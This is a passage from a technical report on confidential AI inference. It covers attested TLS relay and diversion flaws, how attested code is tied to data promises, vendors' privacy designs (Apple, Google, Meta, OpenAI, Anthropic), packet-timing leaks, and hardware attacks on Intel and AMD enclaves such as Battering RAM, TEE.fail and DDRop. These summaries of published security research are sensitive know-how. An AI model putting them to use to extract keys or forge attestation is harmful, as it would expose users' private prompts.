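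The AMD version adds a step because the chip's launch measurement covers only a layer of Azure firmware inside the virtual machine. This firmware runs a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, which records everything that loads afterwards in its own registers. One register, PCR9, covers the kernel's startup command, which contains a hash of the main file system. Cohere's policy specifies the approved versions of the Azure firmware, but the customer has to trust that firmware to record the rest correctly. ANSSI's warning about cloud companies' software inside confidential virtual machines applies here.

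Cohere also treats old firmware differently on AMD and Intel processors. AMD firmware versions must meet the policy's minimum, while an "OutOfDate" status on Intel produces a warning rather than a failure. Cohere says this status can be acceptable, depending on which security advisories apply, but is worth reviewing for sensitive work. A customer who checks only the overall verdict could therefore send prompts to a machine with a published firmware flaw.

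The customer can see these fields in a web app, behind a green shield next to each model. Cohere cautions that this display isn't tied to the customer's actual connection, so the proxy's check is the one to rely on. Each answer also comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's own software can verify.

### A verified machine and a different connection

Cohere's proxy encrypts the prompt itself. Many other systems use attested TLS, which combines attestation with the ordinary encryption of web traffic. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, a 2018 paper, put the attestation evidence inside the certificate that a server presents at the start of a connection. This design was practical because it required few changes to existing TLS software.

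*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid server identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors published two findings of this kind.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that attested TLS protocols replaced the usual check of a server's identity with a check of its software. An attacker can then divert a connection to any other machine that runs the same software in a TEE, because that machine passes the same check. An attacker who has compromised one such TEE anywhere in the world could therefore receive connections meant for all the others.

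The second finding, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, is that the protocol allows relay attacks. In a relay attack, the client receives real evidence from a genuine TEE, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine instead of the one it verified. These attacks still worked on a version of the protocol in which the researchers had already fixed diversion.

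#### Seven ways of tying the report to the connection

Designers try to prevent this by including a value from the connection in the signed report. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined four such values and three combinations of them. All seven come from designs that deliver the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on encryption keys.

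| What the report contains | Who used it |
|---|---|
| 1. The random number in the client's TLS greeting | Meta, originally |
| 2. A separate random number for attestation | No product named |
| 3. A value calculated from the opening message (an "early exporter") | No product named |
| 4. The server's public key | No product named |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | No product named |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and, after an update, Meta |
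| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | An earlier draft for an internet standard |

The researchers tested them with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Suppose a client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret *x*, and a server produced that evidence on a connection with secret *y*. The researchers consider the evidence properly bound to the connection only if *x* and *y* are always equal.

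They applied this test to three secrets: the shared secret that the two sides compute at the start, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts application data, such as a prompt. Binding to the third implies binding to the second, which implies binding to the first. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, told the engineers who maintain TLS that none of the seven methods achieved even the first binding.

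Timing limits any design of this kind, because the server has to send its report before its last handshake message, and the key that protects the prompt depends on the whole handshake up to that message. The researchers' repair, which changes one of the handshake messages, covers the second secret but not the third.

#### How much an attacker needs

The seven methods fail under different conditions. If the attestation report contains only a random number, an attacker in the middle can forward the number to a genuine machine and return that machine's report. If the attestation report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE.

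OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) names only Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI computing, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to the record, an attacker must first extract the private key, for example through physical access or a side channel (a leak through timing or similar traces). The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and the record lists the attack's complexity as high.

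How serious this is depends on how likely the key is to leak without the rest of the machine being compromised. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions about the rest of the system, an attacker would need a physical attack to defeat the stronger designs. An attacker who can extract keys from a TEE may well be able to read the prompts there too, in which case the relay adds little. But a key can also leak on its own, through a bug in the code or because someone supplied the key from outside. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) identifies weak random numbers as another cause. The chip's signature on a public key doesn't show how the software generated the private key, or that nobody else has it.

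Cohere's design also depends on a private key. Anyone who obtained the key could read the requests encrypted to it, though Cohere limits the damage by changing the keys from time to time.

#### What the vendors did

The researchers reported the flaw to Cocos AI in October 2025. The company acknowledged the report in December and disclosed the flaw publicly in February 2026. It had no patch when the vulnerability record came out in March, and the record listed only partial measures, such as keeping firmware up to date and setting stricter attestation policies. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept in *TLS and TEEs*, the company's reply, that the design's security depends entirely on one key. They also stress that each connection uses a new key and that an attacker would have to break the TEE's memory protection first. They planned to adopt the researchers' repair and then look into attestation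 after the handshake.

In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each rated 9.1. According to one, Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD report in which the field that ties the report to the connection was empty or missing. Exploiting this flaw doesn't require stealing a key, which arguably makes it more worrying than the original one.

In July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on Contrast. Privasys, another vendor, published several in early September and the next day moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype has been archived since July 22.

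Meta changed its specification from the first method to the sixth, but its October 2026 paper still describes a report that the server makes during the handshake. In September, Sardar and colleagues counted Meta's system and Contrast as still vulnerable. Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack in its audit, which used no formal methods, but it has since recommended basing the attestation on a value derived from the whole handshake. Meta has also begun logging which individual chips may run its service. That should make diversion harder, because owning a genuine AMD chip is no longer enough.

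Anjuna, a confidential computing company, responded to the press coverage with *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), which argues that the fault lies in one way of joining attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Anjuna sells an alternative, so it has an interest in this reading, but the researchers' results, which concern protocols rather than chips, support it.

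#### Work on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group called SEAT for carrying attestation evidence over secure connections. The group is building formal verification into its standards work, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The main draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn on July 23. A successor draft keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second attestation afterwards.

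Sardar and colleagues want developers to drop the first stage. They argue that it only adds complexity, because a long connection needs repeated attestation anyway. A report made after the handshake can also include a value that only the two ends of that connection can calculate. Their paper is an individual submission, not an IETF position, and Sardar co-authored the competing proposal for attestation after the handshake. Other IETF participants have independently reproduced the attacks.

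One drawback of attestation after the handshake, as the Cocos AI engineers point out, is that the connection is open before the client knows what is at the other end. A client can deal with this by requesting attestation immediately and withholding the prompt until the check passes. Other proposals leave the handshake unchanged. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services* presents a system that adds attestation to existing TLS applications without changing them. *TEE Anchor* would have the machine also prove which organization it belongs to, so that a customer could reject a genuine TEE that belongs to the wrong organization.

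## Linking attested code to a data promise

A customer who has made all these checks knows the hash of the software that will read the prompt, but not what that software does with the prompt. In May 2026, Miller's *Is private inference real yet?* examined the models that Phala offered on attested hardware through a service called RedPill. All of them started from a development image that let the operator log in to the machine remotely. The hardware had measured the startup script that supplied the login keys, so the attestation was accurate and the hash matched. Miller wrote that "no client-side check can close this" gap.

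A hash supports a promise about data only once somebody has read the code and confirmed that it does what was promised. That person has to know that the hardware measured this same code, and customers have to find out when it changes. The code must also give operators no access to the running system and keep no copies of the data. Even then, an operator who can identify one customer's requests could send them to a single machine it has tampered with.

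### Reading the right code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic include an optional requirement that customers can audit how their data moves through the software, to confirm that nothing saves, copies or logs it. A system can be confidential without meeting this requirement, but its customers then have to trust both the model's owner and the company that runs the machines.

In a shared-source arrangement, the model's owner and the cloud company can both read the code, which protects them from each other, but the customer cannot read it. Only open source lets the customer, or an expert the customer hires, look for code that logs prompts.

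A provider can publish the code without exposing the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs them. The loader can't contain secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. The same loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change.

The machine runs a binary, the file of instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, and the hardware measures that file. A company could publish clean source code and compile something else, or an intruder on the build machines could add code without the company's knowledge. If one party controls the build, everyone else has to trust its claim that the binary matches the published source.

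A reproducible build solves this problem because the same source always produces the same file, so an outsider can build it independently and compare hashes. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into a container and then into an image for the TEE, because a single differing timestamp would change the hash. If the build isn't reproducible, reviewers can use tools that compare a binary with its source, but this takes more work and leaves more room for doubt.

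Apple mainly publishes the binaries. Researchers can study the files that the hash covers without having to trust a build process, but machine code is much harder to read than source code.

Most of the software in an image usually comes from outside the company, so reading only the company's own code leaves most of the image unchecked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a flaw in the Linux kernel, the Docker container software or PyTorch, a library for running models, would endanger the whole TEE. They recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

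Publishing code also protects customers only if someone capable reads it. According to Miller, several smaller providers build on dstack, an open-source toolkit for running software in TEEs. Apart from a 2025 audit of dstack by zkSecurity, he found no professional audits of this software, and none of the providers he knew of had a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covered it. Volunteers do much of the reviewing, and four of their reviews, including Miller's own, missed the same flaw in one service's encryption.

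### A public record of every version

Providers update their software often, and a review of one version doesn't cover the next. Some services therefore record each version in a transparency log, and their client programs refuse to connect to servers running software that isn't listed there. A provider can still write a version that copies prompts, but it can't process customers' prompts with it without leaving a permanent public entry.

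A customer can't tell from the log whether anybody has read the new version yet. Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build when it announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Willison (2024) thought this transparency and the technical enforcement behind it were the most impressive part of the design. But under the terms in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after logging it, while devices accept the software as soon as it is logged. Until the image is published, the user relies on Apple's expectation that somebody would catch a problem later.

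Another provider, NEAR AI, records each new hash on a public blockchain. Miller describes hermes, a client program for NEAR AI that is stricter than Apple's devices. When the hash changes, hermes stops sending prompts until its maintainers have accepted the new version. This closes the gap, but users may lose the service if the maintainers are slow to accept the provider's updates.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can bring back a retired version with a known flaw if some other part of the system still trusts it. Their warning is about the service that releases the keys to the model's weights, but it also applies to a customer's list of accepted hashes. Clients should stop accepting old versions, even though the log should keep their entries forever.

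OpenAI also regards updates as an open problem. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, lists software updates, trust boundaries and incident handling among the challenges of these architectures.

### No logins and no copies

Engineers normally want to log in to a failing server, and anyone who can do that can usually read its memory. In a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes, Apple says that PCC nodes, its servers, have no remote shell (a way to type commands on a distant machine) or interactive debugging tools, and can't enter developer mode. These are properties of the software image, so a researcher can check them by inspecting the image.

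Even without logins, cloud companies can still copy, reconfigure or shut down machines through administration interfaces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise restricting these interfaces too, but concede that outsiders have trouble verifying such restrictions. Amazon says its staff can't get into machines built on its Nitro system, and it had the security consultancy NCC Group review that claim in 2023.

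The ban on copies has to include logs. Apple requires that PCC use personal data only to answer the request and retain none of it afterwards, even for debugging. Engineers still need to know when something breaks, so PCC releases some log entries and metrics, but only the kinds that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. A general-purpose log could expose user data by accident, because an error message can easily include part of the prompt that caused it.

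Apple also deals with data left behind by accident. Each PCC machine encrypts its disk with random keys that it discards on restart, which makes anything written earlier unreadable. The machines also periodically recycle their programs' memory.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple's no-retention claim can't hold for every use of such a system. The claim may hold if PCC only answers requests, the only use Apple described, but training a model on the data would mean retaining it.

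Even if the model server writes nothing to disk, other features can store data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include prompt caches, document searches and calls to outside tools among the data that a confidential system may have to handle. An auditor would have to check each of these paths too.

### Hiding one user among many

If an attacker has secretly compromised one machine out of 10,000 and requests are spread at random, the attacker sees about one in 10,000 requests and can't choose whose. But an attacker who can steer a particular journalist's requests to that machine needs only that machine to see them. Apple calls the defence against this "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker should be unable to target a specific person without attacking the system so broadly that somebody would probably notice.

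To do this, a device using PCC first obtains single-use credentials through blind signatures, which let Apple confirm that a device may use the service without later being able to tell which device is using a given credential. The device then sends its request using Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), through a relay run by another company. That company can see the device's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address. Apple's load balancer then picks a group of machines without information identifying the user, and the device encrypts the request so that only those machines can read it.

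This depends on the relay company and Apple not sharing what they know. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes collusion between them as a remaining risk. Attestation can't rule out such collusion, because the relay isn't part of the attested machine.

Meta's service for WhatsApp also uses a relay, and the same essay describes a related finding from the Trail of Bits audit. OHTTP requires the phone to encrypt its request with a public key. If Meta could give one person a unique key, it could recognise that person's requests even with the address hidden. The relay therefore protects users only if everyone gets the same key and the phone can verify this.

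Business customers' identities may be harder to hide. The designs above serve consumer features that don't charge per request, whereas a provider that sells API access has to know whom to bill. A company that signs in with its own account key identifies itself, unless billing is separate from the request.

### What outsiders can inspect at each company

#### Apple

Apple gives outside researchers the most material to examine. Besides the images and the log, it has released the source code of selected components, along with a Virtual Research Environment that runs on an ordinary Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains that researchers can use it to inspect releases, check the log's consistency, and run, modify and debug a copy of the server software. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious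 flaws they report.

Until recently, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how PCC is being extended to Google Cloud, for new models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. The machines there use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved.

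Apple no longer owns the building or the chips, so it has added protections. It keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which should make it harder to slip in a modified machine. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one chipmaker's keys would not be enough to forge it.

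Inside each machine, a separate process first reads the network data, the step most exposed to malicious input. The attested keys are kept in their own confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside inputs. The shared software that runs the model restarts after a short time. Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop someone with privileged access to the host. It also applies the same transparency rules to the host's software as to the software that reads the prompt.

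Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set of these protections during its summer preview. It promised to publish all the binaries, to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode through its bounty programme, and to release an updated security guide later in the year.

In 2024, Trail of Bits called Apple's original design far better than many existing ones. Its comments concern what Apple had published before launch, so they are not an audit of the running service.

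#### Google

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, initially for Pixel phone features such as summaries of voice recordings. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in an environment Google describes as sealed. The phone checks an attestation and sets up an encrypted channel before it sends anything, and relays hide the phone's address. Google says the system discards the user's inputs and the model's answers when the session ends, and that Google's administrators have no access to the data.

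Outsiders can read Google's technical description and a public report from NCC Group, which examined the system in 2025. NCC Group found that, under certain conditions, someone might identify a user from the timing of traffic through the address-hiding relay. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many simultaneous users makes the timings noisy. The reviewers also found three problems in the attestation code that could let an attacker disrupt the service or interfere with the protocol. Google said it was working on mitigations.

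NCC Group concluded overall that Google had robustly limited the risk of rogue employees or outsiders seeing user data, with the large exception that Google as an organisation could decide otherwise. The system runs on Google's own hardware and under its central control software, so users still have to trust the company.

#### Meta

Outsiders learned more about past flaws from the audit of Meta's Private Processing, the WhatsApp service, than from the audit of any other design. Even someone who had read every line of the measured code would have missed two of the flaws described earlier: the settings that loaded after the measurement and the unmeasured hardware tables.

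The public log at Cloudflare lets anyone see how many versions Meta has approved and when. Meta has also published a design paper and opened the service to its bug bounty. The audit doesn't cover versions Meta has added to the log since launch.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese outlet's account of the event, lists it as one of two parts of a package called Private Intelligence, alongside Private Safety Processing, the automated misuse review described above.

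On November 25, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes prompts and answers that stay encrypted outside "attested confidential environments", which even OpenAI's engineers should be unable to see into. OpenAI says it is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the product is still in alpha testing and OpenAI has not announced a price.

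Both reports repeat OpenAI's statement that customers can verify the controls, but neither mentions published code or binaries, a transparency log or an outside review. Customers in the test may get more evidence under contract, but the public can't yet judge whether the attested software keeps the promise. OpenAI is also the only company here whose service is meant for businesses from the start, so it will have to explain how it handles accounts and billing if it wants to claim that it can't single out a customer.

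#### Anthropic's design paper

*Confidential Inference Systems*, the paper quoted throughout this section, is a set of design principles from June 2025. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) announced it as the result of a research collaboration. Neither the paper nor the announcement mentions a deployment, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has since built a service for customers on the design. Miller's November 2026 review of the field still describes Anthropic's contribution as a white paper.

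Much of the paper concerns a second purpose that customers may overlook, which is keeping the model's weights secret from the cloud company. A system could do that well and still leave prompts readable. The paper treats protecting weights and protecting prompts as independent aims.

For customers' data, Anthropic instead offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system announced in September 2026 that stores monitoring data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys. 凤凰网 reports that automated alerts go straight to the customer, with no manual review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic planned to make the system generally available in the autumn at no charge beyond the customer's cloud costs. The customer holds the stored copy but gets no attestation of the software that processes the prompt.

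| Design | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders can inspect | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024, now also on Google Cloud | Release binaries, log, some source code, research tools | Comments on the design by Trail of Bits |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use since 2025 | Technical description, reviewers' report | NCC Group, 2025 |
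| Meta's Private Processing | In use | Log of hashes, design paper, auditors' findings | Trail of Bits, before launch |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | In testing with a few customers | Product description | None announced |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' paper | No known deployment | The paper | Not applicable |

A system built from parts that anyone can buy could offer similar openness. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU, with attestation of both chips and tamper-proof software logs. In tests with a small language model, Llama-3 8B, the researchers found that their additions used a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time per request, not counting any overhead from the protected hardware. Nobody has shown that the prototype works at the scale of the companies above. But the results suggest that the checks take little computing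 time, and that saving it isn't why a provider would leave them out.

### Components that customers can't read

Apple has released source code for only some components of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so researchers must reverse-engineer the rest from binaries. For PCC on its own chips, Apple does provide the boot code and the security chip's firmware unencrypted, which it had not done for its other products.

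Companies that buy their chips from others can offer less evidence. A GPU that matches NVIDIA's reference values is running firmware that NVIDIA approved. But the customer usually can't read that firmware, or the low-level code inside an Intel or AMD processor, and so can't check that the approved code is harmless. The Azure firmware inside Cohere's virtual machines poses the same problem one layer up.

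Pattern Labs and Anthropic list supply-chain attacks among the risks that builders of attested systems inherit. An attacker could plant malicious functions in a vendor's product before it reaches the data centre by changing the vendor's source code or tampering with the hardware in transit. The attestation would then accurately describe a compromised product.

Apple's requirement of two independent vendors gives partial protection, since an attacker would have to compromise both. It helps less against an unintentional error in a single component that handles the prompt in readable form. The GPU, for example, has to process the unencrypted values, whoever vouches for it.

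How much closed firmware matters depends on whom the customer is worried about. A system with closed firmware can still protect a hospital against curious employees or a breached log server. It offers less assurance against a government that could compel the chipmaker, and reading the provider's own code doesn't change that.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal

People who can't read a prompt may still learn what it is about. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending it in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece or the time between pieces. An internet provider, someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or the owner of the machine that hosts a TEE can see both.

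In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much packet sizes and times reveal about a conversation with a language model. They asked 28 models from major providers 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations using only the packet data. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of these conversations they found with how often the ones they flagged were correct.

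A real eavesdropper would have to find a few such conversations among many others, so the researchers estimated how the classifier would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, the classifier could be set so that every conversation it flagged was about money laundering, and it would still catch between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. That is enough for a state that wants to find some of the people asking about a banned subject and can accept missing most of them.

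The attack detects only a topic that the eavesdropper chose and trained for in advance, and it doesn't recover the text. The experiment used one topic and single questions, and longer conversations could be easier or harder to classify.

The researchers tried three defences: adding random padding to each piece, grouping several pieces before sending them, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Padding and fake packets also use extra bandwidth, and grouping makes the answer arrive in visible bursts.

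Microsoft told the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to its streamed answers, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI deployed a defence. Microsoft judged that its own fix reduced the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. Some other providers had not acted when the study came out.

Attestation doesn't hide the size and timing of network packets, because a TEE protects memory and the packets have to leave it. A perfectly attested service that streams its answers without padding would be as exposed as an ordinary one. Padding code inside the TEE would at least be part of the measured software, so a reviewer could confirm it is there. Customers can also ask for the answer in one piece, which Microsoft recommends for sensitive subjects. An eavesdropper then sees only the total length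 and how long the model took.

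## Published attacks on the processors that attestation relies on

Every check on an attestation depends on the processor keeping other people out of the protected memory and keeping its signing key secret. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly defeated both protections on Intel's and AMD's server chips.

How much an attack should worry a customer depends mostly on the access the attacker needs. Some attacks require only control of the host's software, which administrators have and remote intruders can gain. TEEs are designed to stop both groups. Other attacks require physical access to the server's memory modules, and Intel and AMD don't promise to prevent those attacks.

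### Memory encryption without replay protection

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor, connected to it by wires called the memory bus. For a TEE, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it after reading it back, so the modules and wires carry only ciphertext (encrypted data).

Intel and AMD use a standard cipher, AES, in a mode with three inputs: a secret key *K*, the address *a* where the data will go, and the data *P* itself. The ciphertext is

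*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

The processor encrypts the same data differently at different addresses, but nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

This lets someone who can see the ciphertext tell when a value returns to what it was before. If only a few values are possible, the observer can also learn what each looks like in encrypted form and recognise it later, without finding the key.

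Old ciphertext also stays valid, so if an attacker puts yesterday's ciphertext back at its old address (a replay), it decrypts correctly to yesterday's data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, and call the missing guarantee freshness.

Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs did protect against replay. To do this, the processor must keep a tamper-proof record of the latest version of every block of memory and check it on each access. This bookkeeping grows with the amount of memory protected. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up these guarantees to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the old limit would have ruled out protecting a large model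 this way.

Software on the host can't normally exploit the missing freshness, because the processor also restricts which memory that software can write to. On AMD chips, the Reverse Map Table records the owner of each page of memory, and the processor stops the host from writing to a confidential virtual machine's pages. The table doesn't protect against someone who can tamper with the wires between the processor and memory.

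### Attacks through the host's software

Heracles (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) is a chosen-plaintext attack that exploits AMD's deterministic encryption. The attacker can have data of its own choosing encrypted and compare the results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) groups Heracles with attacks in which the hypervisor, the host program that runs the virtual machines, infers some of the data by watching the ciphertext change. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which can keep the ciphertext from the hypervisor. AMD added it in response to earlier ciphertext attacks.

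StackWarp (2026) exploits a flaw in how threads on the same AMD core share the circuitry that tracks a program's stack, its short-term working memory. A malicious host can use it to corrupt data in a confidential virtual machine or change which instructions it runs. AMD fixed this and several similar flaws by updating its firmware and microcode (the low-level code inside the processor). It also raised the version numbers in attestation reports, so a customer's program can refuse any machine without the fix. Cohere's requirement that threads don't share cores should also help.

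Other attacks prevent the protection from ever taking effect. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor sets up the Reverse Map Table when the machine starts. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can reroute the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass even though the table is not in place. The host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. An earlier attack, Fabricked, manipulated the same internal routing.

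*SKYFALL*, which AMD tracks as CVE-2026-40671, recovers data that a confidential virtual machine left in the processor's cache. It partly exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a previous group of attacks.

Intel's TDX has had software flaws as well. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host can infer sensitive data by watching how a confidential virtual machine uses shared resources such as caches. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. The provider therefore has to fix the problem in its own software, and a customer would need a code reviewer to confirm the fix. Intel itself has released updates for flaws in the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages these virtual machines.

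#### Faking an up-to-date chip

Updates protect customers only if attackers can't fake the version number. AMD tries to ensure this with a chain of hashes. For firmware version *v*, numbered from 0 to 255, the chip hashes its fused root secret 255 − *v* times, so five times for version 250 and four for version 251. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks version 250 and takes its secret can calculate the secrets for older versions but not for version 251. The chip repeats this for each layer of firmware and derives its signing key from the result. Meta's corrected version check for WhatsApp depends on this design.

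Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. The attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which the server's remote management system allows. They first exploited a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the secret against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover it. Anyone with the root secret can sign attestation reports that show any firmware version, including the newest.

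The researchers told AMD about the two steps in January and April 2026. AMD published a security brief on the first in May. It replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on the second, because the attack depends on the first step, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But AMD's remedy for that flaw was to let customers detect outdated firmware through attestation, and a stolen root secret defeats that check. An update also cannot change the start-up code in existing chips. The published result covers Milan, not AMD's later generations.

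### Attacks through the memory modules

#### BadRAM

Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size. In BadRAM (2024), researchers altered this chip to make a module appear larger than it was. This gave some protected memory a second address, through which an attacker could reach it. The researchers needed less than $10 of equipment to fake AMD attestation reports and insert backdoors into confidential virtual machines, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

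AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10. It also says that privileged software could carry out the attack if a memory module doesn't comply with the relevant standard, so BadRAM doesn't always need physical access. AMD's firmware now checks for such double addresses at startup. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the attestation report shows whether the firmware completed this check.

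#### Battering RAM

A start-up check can't catch double addresses that appear later. Battering RAM, published in September 2025, creates them with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The board costs less than $50 and works with DDR4, an older type of server memory.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, summarises the results. On the server version of Intel's SGX, the researchers moved ciphertext from a victim's TEE into one they controlled and read it there. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while starting one with a backdoor. AMD's security processor then attested the backdoored machine as the legitimate one.

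AMD states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no mitigations. Intel pointed to an extra encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

#### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap (October 2025) also targets DDR4 memory, but it only reads traffic on the memory bus. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the equipment from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They used it to extract the attestation key from a server running SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel replied, as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access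 and no protection against replay.

Later that month, the same group extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the new version TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of listening to a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, a soldering iron and outdated instruments.

Researchers recovered an Intel attestation key by watching the encrypted memory traffic during a single signing operation. The machine's status was "UpToDate", the value that Cohere tells its customers to look for. They also attacked an AMD Zen 5 system with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext but doesn't stop someone from reading it off the wires. On that system, they took signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key.

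Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the affected processors, and says the work doesn't change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out mitigations.

#### DDRop

TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice, but DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, runs at full speed. Its parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes and run the rest of the attack through software. It makes the memory module silently discard chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

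De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop on Intel TDX to switch a victim's confidential virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and then restore the original settings. The victim's attestation status didn't change. An attacker could therefore read a customer's prompt even if the customer had correctly checked the debug field before sending it.

The researchers also gave their own backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so Intel's firmware produced a valid report for it. TDX's stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks the debug attack but not this forgery. DDRop also affects server SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, although the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX. They disclosed their findings to Intel and AMD in advance.

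| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | Equipment cost | Chipmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to a memory module, or in some cases only privileged software | Under $10 | AMD updated its firmware |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | An interposer and control of the host | Under $50 | Out of scope, no fix |
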